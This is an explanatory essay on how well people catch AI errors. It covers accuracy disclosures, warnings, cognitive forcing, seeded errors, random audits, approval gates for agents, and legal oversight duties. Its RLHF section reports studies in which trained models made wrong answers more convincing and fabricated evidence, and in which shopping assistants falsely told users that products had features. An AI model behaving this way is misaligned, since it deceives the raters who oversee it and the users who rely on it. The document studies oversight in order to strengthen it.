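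Long documents pose a different problem, because the error rate depends on whether it is measured per document or per claim. Suppose that 30% of an AI's reports contain one false claim and each report makes 50 claims. Only 0.6% of the claims are then false, so a reviewer who checks them one by one may go pages at a time finding almost nothing wrong, even if they know that 30% of the reports contain an error.

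The largest difference between reviewing AI advice and the task Kunar and colleagues studied is in what the reviewer knows. They made sure that participants could recognise a tumour and that each one was clearly visible to anyone who looked straight at it. A reviewer of AI advice can look straight at a false claim about tax law, or a subtle bug, and see nothing unusual. The table shows how the catch rate depends on sensitivity and the expected error rate, for reviewers who use the best criterion when misses and false alarms are equally bad.

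| Sensitivity (d′) | Errors caught when expecting 30% | Errors caught when expecting 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7% | almost none |

A knowledgeable reviewer who wrongly believes errors are rare catches about as many as a moderately knowledgeable one who knows they are common. A reviewer with little knowledge catches few errors even when they know how common errors are. If a reviewer cannot tell errors from correct answers at all (a sensitivity of zero), learning that the AI errs 30% of the time instead of 2% could only give them a reason to look for another source.

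## Ways to make reliance follow the AI's accuracy

When people follow wrong advice less often, they may have become better at recognising it, or they may be accepting less advice of every kind. Suppose the calorie AI gives 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and a person accepts 80% of each. If a warning lowers both rates to 50%, the person accepts nine fewer wrong answers but also 18 fewer right ones. If it lowers only the rate for wrong answers, the person avoids the same nine errors and still accepts as many right answers as before. These outcomes look the same in a study that reports only the fall in over-reliance, so researchers need to test a remedy on right advice as well as wrong advice.

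In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback on the right answer after every decision changed how much people relied on good and bad advisers. But someone who could get the right answer every time would hardly need the AI, so practical remedies have to work with less feedback.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

An accuracy figure can't reveal which answers are wrong, but it can help people decide whether to follow the AI or themselves.

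In the lie-detection study *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, participants read five transcripts in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Some participants learned how many it got right before choosing. The table shows how often people switched, as a share of all transcripts.

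| AI's accuracy | People's accuracy alone | Switched, not knowing AI's accuracy | Switched, knowing AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% |

When people were not shown the accuracy figure, they relied on the worst AI about as much as on the best, and on average expected each to be right on three transcripts out of five. When they were shown it, they relied less on the two weaker AIs. Disclosing the figure therefore helped people tell which AIs were more accurate, but it did not help them judge whether a particular guess by an AI was right.

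People still did not make full use of the accuracy figure. Those with the AI that was 20% accurate would have done better by never switching to its guess, and those with the AI that was 60% accurate would have done better by switching whenever it disagreed with them. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the second group disagreed with the AI on about 65% of transcripts and took its guess in only about a third of those cases. People's average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, although only 37% of the guesses were right, so the 60% AI did not seem better than they were.

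The accuracy figure was also unusually informative because it described the AI's performance on the same transcripts people were judging. A real product's accuracy is usually measured on questions other than the ones its users ask.

### Summaries of past performance

If people overrate themselves, telling them how well they have been doing might help. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) tested this with 162 students who judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right. Students got about 95% of the easy displays right, but did little better than chance on the hard ones. They could request a recommendation from an algorithm, which they knew was right 70% of the time on both kinds, so the best strategy was to use it for every hard display and no easy ones.

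After each block of 80 displays, some students saw a summary of their accuracy on easy and hard displays and how often they had used the algorithm. Overall, the summaries made no difference to how often students requested recommendations. But among students who had trained only on easy displays, those who saw summaries requested recommendations on 15% of displays, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students may have used the summaries to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

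In another experiment with 65 students, the summaries also showed the algorithm's accuracy, and half the students read that their best strategy was to use it for the hard displays. Those students requested it on 56% of the hard displays, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups got 65% and 63% of the hard displays right. They would have gotten about 70% right by following the algorithm every time.

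Students learned to recognize when they needed help, since they requested it mostly on hard displays. But after asking, they agreed with the recommendation at least 83% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong. On easy displays they could see the algorithm's mistakes and often overruled them.

A summary did increase reliance in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, but that model was better than nearly everyone at the whole task. Liang's students were better than the algorithm on half the displays and had to wait a second for each recommendation, so they had more reason to rely on themselves.

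### Warning people about errors

Designers could also describe the AI's accuracy as a risk of error. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify pictures of tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples. Its recommendations were correct for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

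Each of the 175 students in the first experiment learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Message | Errors while using the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
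|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | none | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | none | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's risk of error than its accuracy. Their first experiment gives only weak support for this, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. The only reliable difference was that people told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, the "80% correct" group estimated 35% and the "20% wrong" group 27%. People told nothing estimated 22%, the closest to the true 17%, but they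 followed the most wrong advice, so knowing roughly how often the AI erred was not enough to make them resist its errors.

In the first two experiments, the messages did not noticeably increase mistakes on samples where the AI was right, as a good remedy should not. But the AI's errors were easy to see in these experiments: people who never had the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples it got wrong. A warning can prompt people to look more carefully, but if they can't see the errors even then, it can only make them accept the AI's advice less often.

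In the third experiment, the general warning also failed to repeat its earlier success, making no reliable difference while people were using the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that it still helped afterwards, because only the unwarned group then did reliably worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weak. The sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment also had almost no effect.

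### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes it harder for people to accept advice without thinking. It began in fields like medicine and aviation, with checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021, for example by having people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. In tasks with a single decision, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

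When people answer before seeing the AI's answer, disagreements can show them where to check. On a two-option question, a person who disagrees with a wrong AI answer must be right. So if people check only the answers they disagree with, the share of the AI's errors they check equals their own accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. The table assumes that the AI is right 70% of the time and that its errors are independent of the person's.

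| How often the person is right | Answers they disagree with and check | AI errors among the answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% of all its errors |
| 60% | 46% | 60% |
| 80% | 38% | 80% |

When people answer a question before seeing the AI's answer, those who know the subject check fewer of the AI's answers and find more errors than those who guess. Guessers do no better than if they tossed a coin to decide which answers to check. Answering first therefore helps least with errors that are completely hidden.

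More recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

#### Three interventions compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to the advice itself. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a US law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose chickpeas or jelly beans they had to estimate the number of. Everyone answered first, saw advice written by GPT-4o and then answered again. Some people saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with colour marking the words where the model's uncertainty was higher, or without the final answer, which they had to work out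 from the rest.

The table shows how often people adopted the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

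Bo and colleagues judged the interventions mainly by the ratio in the last column. This ratio can rise when people simply become more reluctant to follow advice, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose someone follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.33. Under the bell-curve model, the same person with only a stricter standard might follow 50% and 28%, a ratio of 1.8.

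The reminder also did well on a stricter test. People who saw it followed less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more right advice, so the gap between the two widened from 10 to 27 percentage points. It was also the only intervention that reliably improved the ratio, though it did not do so on the jars. But the researchers compared this ratio twelve times across the two tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one result this strong could easily arise by chance.

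Leaving out the answer had a clear drawback in the jar task, where people had to finish a calculation to find the AI's estimate. It mostly made them less likely to use any advice, whether helpful or unhelpful. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

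The trial can't show whether answering first helps, because everyone answered before seeing the advice. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues warn that people might learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer, so even a real benefit might not last through months of use.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives people something to inspect besides the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions with answers from an AI that was right on half of them. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants received no feedback.

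| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Questions people got right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

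People accepted most of the wrong answers even when the AI gave sources. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to open links, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. Some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so irrelevant or invented sources could increase over-reliance.

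Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those with consistent explanations. A contradiction can reveal an error to someone who doesn't know the answer. However, only three questions had such explanations, and their wrong answers may have been less believable for other reasons.

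Showing sources and contradictions probably helps because it makes the AI's answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. If readers can't check an explanation without already knowing the subject, the error stays hidden, and the explanation may make it more persuasive.

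### Practice at finding the AI's faults

People might get better at checking advice if they first practise on answers and are later told what was wrong with them. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI advised them and highlighted the words that most influenced its judgment. There were two rounds of ten reviews, and the AI was right on eight in each round.

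Between the rounds, most participants did a debugging exercise with eight other reviews. They corrected misleading highlights, decided whether the AI's advice was right, and then learned what they had missed. The researchers hoped this would teach participants when to trust the advice.

| Measure | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
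| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

After the exercise, participants followed less of the AI's correct advice and were no better at resisting its wrong advice. The exercise may have given them a poor impression of the AI, because it was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but only two of the ten in each round. Participants would have done better to follow the AI every time, but both before and after the exercise they thought it had got only about six in ten reviews right.

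He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. But the changes between rounds did not differ reliably between the exercise group and a control group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the decline, as sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. The study shows no benefit from the exercise and gives only weak evidence of harm.

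### Planting known errors

An organisation can also measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Airports have done this for more than two decades with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners report them. The software then tells the screener that the weapon was not real.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes a similar method for AI agents, in which an employer would plant known errors in an agent's output and use the ones a reviewer missed to decide when that person needs a break, different work or more training. The paper reports no test of this, but Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that planted errors can reveal lapses that ordinary approval records do not.

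#### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 60%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n items is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.136

or about 14 percentage points. The reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors, and a margin of five points takes about 370.

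Detecting a decline in a reviewer's catch rate is even harder. If the reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors in January and 22 of 50 in June, the rate has fallen by 16 percentage points, but the margin of error for the difference is about 19 points, so the drop could be chance. If one output in 100 contains a seeded error, the reviewer must check 5,000 outputs for each measurement. An employer could pool results from several reviewers, but would then learn less about each one.

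The employer also needs to include outputs known to be right, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly flags them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit whatever is measured.

#### When the planted errors are too easy

Seeded errors are misleading if they are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. Half the seeded errors are obvious, so the reviewer catches 60% of them. If only a tenth of the AI's real errors are obvious, the reviewer catches

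0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%

of those. If the reviewer finds 60 real errors, the employer will assume from the 60% rate that there were 100 and that 40 got through. In fact there were about 167, and about 107 got through. More seeded errors of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

When real errors are hidden, it is hard to avoid seeding errors that are easier to catch than the real ones. The most convenient errors to seed are those reviewers have already caught, which are by definition ones they can catch. Errors found another way, such as through a later measurement, are better because they can include ones reviewers missed. Made-up errors may also have a style that reviewers learn to recognise.

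#### What planting errors does to the reviewer

Seeding errors also makes errors more common, which can make reviewers more willing to object. They then catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs, which may be worthwhile if a missed error would do serious harm. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the employer kept seeding errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose regularly moving reviewers between tasks, or between work with and without AI. This might counter a decline like the one Anthropic saw in its testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. But it could also move people away just as they learn an agent's typical mistakes, and it can't help reviewers who don't know enough to recognise an error.

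### Checking a random sample

Random audits avoid the problem of unrealistic seeded errors because they use the AI's real output. Someone picks outputs at random and finds the right answer for each, even if the output doesn't look suspicious.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 answers and 300 are wrong, an error rate of 30%. A reviewer checks the 200 answers that look suspicious and finds that 120 are wrong. The other 180 errors are among the 800 answers that seemed fine, which the reviewer didn't check. The reviewer will estimate the AI's error rate at 60% if they assume the checked answers were typical, or at 12% if they assume every unchecked answer was right.

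A random sample of 100 would contain about 30 errors, giving an estimated error rate of about 30%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The estimate can still be wrong by chance, but it isn't biased, because the sample is as likely to include a convincing error as an obvious one.

The reviewer doesn't have to give up checking suspicious answers. They can check all 200 of those and a random 50 of the other 800. If 11 of the 50 are wrong, the estimated number of errors is

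120 + 800 × 11/50 = 296

The reviewer checked one in 16 of the answers that had seemed fine, so each error in that random sample counts as 16 in the estimate. The reviewer had suspected 120 of an estimated 296 real errors, a catch rate of 41%. Because the random sample had only 50 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 59%.

Random audits take more work when errors are rare. To find 50 real errors, an auditor would have to check about 170 answers if the AI were wrong 30% of the time, but 2,500 if it were wrong 2% of the time. At the lower error rate, seeded errors are a more practical way to measure the catch rate, and the few real errors an audit finds can serve as models for the seeded ones.

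Late answers don't bias an estimate of the AI's accuracy, as long as someone recorded the advice and the right answers eventually arrive for the whole sample. Partial feedback causes bias when people are more likely to learn about noticeable errors. For example, a company that relies on complaints hears only about the mistakes that customers recognise.

A person who asks an AI to estimate the calories in their lunch could roll a die each day and weigh the ingredients whenever they roll a six. That would give them about 30 true calorie counts in six months. The die would keep the rate of checking the same, so growing trust in the AI would no longer lead to less checking. The counts might also reveal a pattern in the AI's errors.

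The audit still needs a more accurate way to check the AI's answers than the reviewer's own judgment. An auditor who misses errors in the sample will underestimate the AI's error rate, even if they chose the sample at random.

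## What this means for oversight that depends on people catching mistakes

Companies and lawmakers often count on people to catch an AI's mistakes. People rate the answers that a model learns from, approve an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, and sign off on automated decisions about jobs or school places. The protection they provide depends on how many outputs they examine and how many of the errors they recognise.

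### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer examines a random 40% of the outputs and catches half of the errors there. That is 200 of the 400 wrong outputs the reviewer looks at, so 800 of the 1,000 errors get through. In general, if a reviewer examines a share x of the outputs and recognises a share r of the errors in them, the number that get through is

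errors × (1 − x × r)

If a second reviewer with the same rates chooses outputs and recognises errors independently of the first, they catch another 160 errors and leave 640. At that rate, getting below 100 would take 11 reviewers in total. But if the second reviewer checks the same outputs and misses the same errors, all 800 still get through. The table compares these cases with other ways to strengthen the review.

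| Review | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer examines 40% and catches half | 800 |
| A second, independent reviewer does the same | 640 |
| A second reviewer examines the same outputs with the same blind spots | 800 |
| A second reviewer has the same blind spots but draws a new random 40% | 680 |
| One reviewer examines everything and catches half | 500 |
| One reviewer examines 40% and catches 90% | 640 |
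| One reviewer examines everything and catches 90% | 100 |

If an AI makes 1,000 errors and nobody on the team can recognise half of them, at least 500 will get through. Checking more outputs or adding colleagues who can't recognise those errors won't lower that minimum.

A catch rate of about half is plausible even for experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct assessments (a sensitivity, d′, of about 1.1). At those rates, a reviewer who examined 4,000 of the outputs in the example would catch 176 errors and reject 360 correct outputs, so about two-thirds of the reviewer's objections would be mistaken.

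Adding AI reviewers can help if they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when several systems review the same paper. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model found 71.6% of planted errors, and all the models together found 83.3%, a similar gain. People were also much more likely than AI to criticise a paper's novelty, while AI was more likely to question particular claims and formulas. A person and an AI may therefore be closer to independent reviewers than two people or two AIs are.

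### When people's ratings train the AI

Errors that people miss while training a model can become more common as a result, unlike errors that a reviewer misses in finished work. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If raters approve a wrong answer, training rewards it as much as a right one.

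Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. They approve 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of its answers. If the model becomes right 70% of the time, approval rises to 85%. Approval also rises to 85% if accuracy stays at 60% but the wrong answers become convincing enough that raters approve 62.5% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, so the model will tend to learn whichever is easier.

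Training can reduce both the number of errors a model makes and the share of them that people catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and raters recognise 50 of them. Training removes 40 of those 50 and none of the others. The model now makes 60 errors and raters recognise 10 of them, so their catch rate has fallen from 50% to 17%.

#### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. The first was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the second was to write short programs. They rewarded the arguments using models that had learned to imitate human judgments. They rewarded the programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people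 in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know which outputs came from the trained models. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
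|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitating judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, imitating general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the outputs were right. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so haste doesn't explain the result. After training, the question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. Models rewarded for being right misled people far less often.

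Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and it left the passages out of the reward models' input entirely. The question-answering models therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though they could still learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

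The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading, because developers normally give a model the text it needs. It is better evidence of what happens when the source of the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones, as is the case with human raters when errors are hidden.

#### Later work on ratings

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied AI shopping assistants before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. Users could see the products' prices but not their features. When one assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a user wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its product data showed that the feature was missing, false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The probabilities that the model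 assigned to the facts changed less than its claims, so training seems mainly to have changed what it told users. A user who buys the product will eventually discover that the feature is missing, but only after the assistant has been rewarded.

Raters sometimes judge questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a response is harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. On such questions, a developer can check whether raters are consistent, but must decide what counts as an error before measuring how often raters catch one.

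### Approving an AI agent's actions

An approval gate pauses an AI agent before a risky action until a person approves it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this person is often also the agent's user, who wants the task finished and has to judge the agent's plan, tools and intermediate results. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train new models on the responses of people whose oversight has already declined.

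Reviewers have limited time, so each extra request can reduce the care they give to the others. Suppose an agent makes 120 requests in a day, 12 of them dangerous, and a reviewer has one hour to check them. Suppose also that each minute spent on a request halves the chance of missing a problem. If the reviewer divides the hour evenly, each request gets 30 seconds, and the reviewer misses 71% of the dangerous ones, or about 8.5 on average.

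Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 20 requests and lets the rest through. The reviewer can spend three minutes on each and misses one dangerous request in eight. If the filter selects ten of the 12 dangerous requests, the reviewer misses an average of 1.25 of them. Adding the two that the filter missed, an average of 3.25 dangerous requests get through. If the filter selects only three of the 12, more than nine get through, which is worse than having the reviewer skim everything. The two approaches perform equally well when the filter selects four.

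#### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this trade-off in a simulation. An AI scored the risk of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a capacity C, then got worse by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%:

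reliability at request n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, for example, reliability is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. The table shows the percentage of dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer received the best share of actions and when they received all of them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Got through at the best share | Got through when the reviewer received everything |
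|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending reviewers every action was always worse than sending them about two-thirds. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The assumption is reasonable, because Anthropic's testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But the best share to send depends on how quickly people tire and how well the filter works. The filter was weak in these simulations because Turan deliberately chose many ambiguous actions.

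A filter needs a definition of "dangerous", and reviewers may not agree on one. Turan had an AI play three reviewers and label the same 125 actions in each role. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Turan used these roles as a stand-in for human reviewers, who might disagree more or less than the roles did.

#### Limiting the reviewer's load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the report recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. It treats the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each request and the share of seeded errors caught as warning signs. It also recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that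 people can reverse, and giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent or undo its work. The report does not test these recommendations.

Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they or others catch given enough time. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of known errors during a normal day and 80% of similar errors with as much time as they need. A lighter load could raise the catch rate by up to 50 percentage points. Reviewers miss the remaining 20% even with extra time, and catching those errors would take better evidence or different reviewers.

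A reviewer's skill can also decline over a longer period. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation gives operators less practice at the tasks they must take over when it fails. A programmer who reviews an agent's code but rarely writes any could become worse at reviewing it. Reid and colleagues recommend that people keep making some decisions themselves, partly to maintain these skills.

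### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment to the Act postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates the amendment to July 2026. According to another law firm, Garrigues, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

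A recruiter who knows about automation bias and has full authority to overrule an AI's ranking of job applicants may still be unable to tell which rankings are wrong. Experiments on warnings give little reason to think that awareness alone will be enough. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could meet many of its requirements without knowing how many errors the overseers find.

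Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check helps less when both people tend to make the same mistakes, as they may well do if they compare the same blurred photographs.

#### Whether a duty to review can do harm

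In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for such oversight and concluded from the evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies can still make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because officials and suppliers can point to the person who checks it. That person may then take the blame for the algorithm's errors.

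The strength of this argument depends on what would have happened without the duty. Suppose the AI in the first example decides 10,000 benefit claims, and 800 mistakes remain after review. If the agency would have used the AI anyway, the review prevents 200 mistakes. If the agency adopted the AI only because a person would review it, the reviewed AI should be compared with the process it replaced. It adds 200 mistakes if caseworkers had been making 600, and removes 400 if they had been making 1,200.

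Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit that justification to public review before adopting the algorithm. Agencies would have to demonstrate how often reviewers catch mistakes rather than assume it.

Apart from catching errors, human review can give someone the authority to halt a system, and give the people it affects somebody to appeal to. An appeal can bring in facts the reviewer never had, such as a missing payslip. These are good reasons to make someone responsible for decisions, but they do not show that the decisions are right. It is also unfair to hold someone responsible for errors that nobody in their position could have recognised.

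### Using people where they can help

Catching a fifth of the errors may still be well worth the reviewer's time. In the first example, the reviewer examines 4,000 outputs to catch 200 errors, or 20 outputs per error. If each output takes three minutes to review, catching one error takes an hour. That hour would be well spent if the error would have wrongly denied someone a benefit.

Reviewers can do better if they concentrate on the outputs an AI is least sure about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, which raters classified as accurate or not. An AI fact-checker classified 87.7% of them correctly, while individual people averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the human raters. When people decided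 those 280 and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

People did better still when the AI showed them its search results and quotations from its sources but not its conclusions. With a majority vote on the 280 sentences, this raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The quotations helped people when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% correct, against 71.3% without help) and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better when it was right (84–86% correct) but worse than people without help when it was wrong.

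The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident, which no person checked. Even if these people had classified all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. Catching an AI's confident errors requires some other check, such as a random audit.

The AI's help also became less useful as people gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out, but the result still suggests that people who keep doing a task themselves can get better at it, and that an organisation should retest an aid as its reviewers gain experience.

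### Debate and critique

Another way to help reviewers is to have an AI argue against the answer. Someone may not notice that an AI's tax advice ignores an exception, but may understand the problem once another AI quotes the rule. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. The adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was similar to the AI in consultancy.

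#### Debates with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, judge factual claims about it. The judges gave an initial answer, questioned either one version of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate) over three rounds, and answered again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

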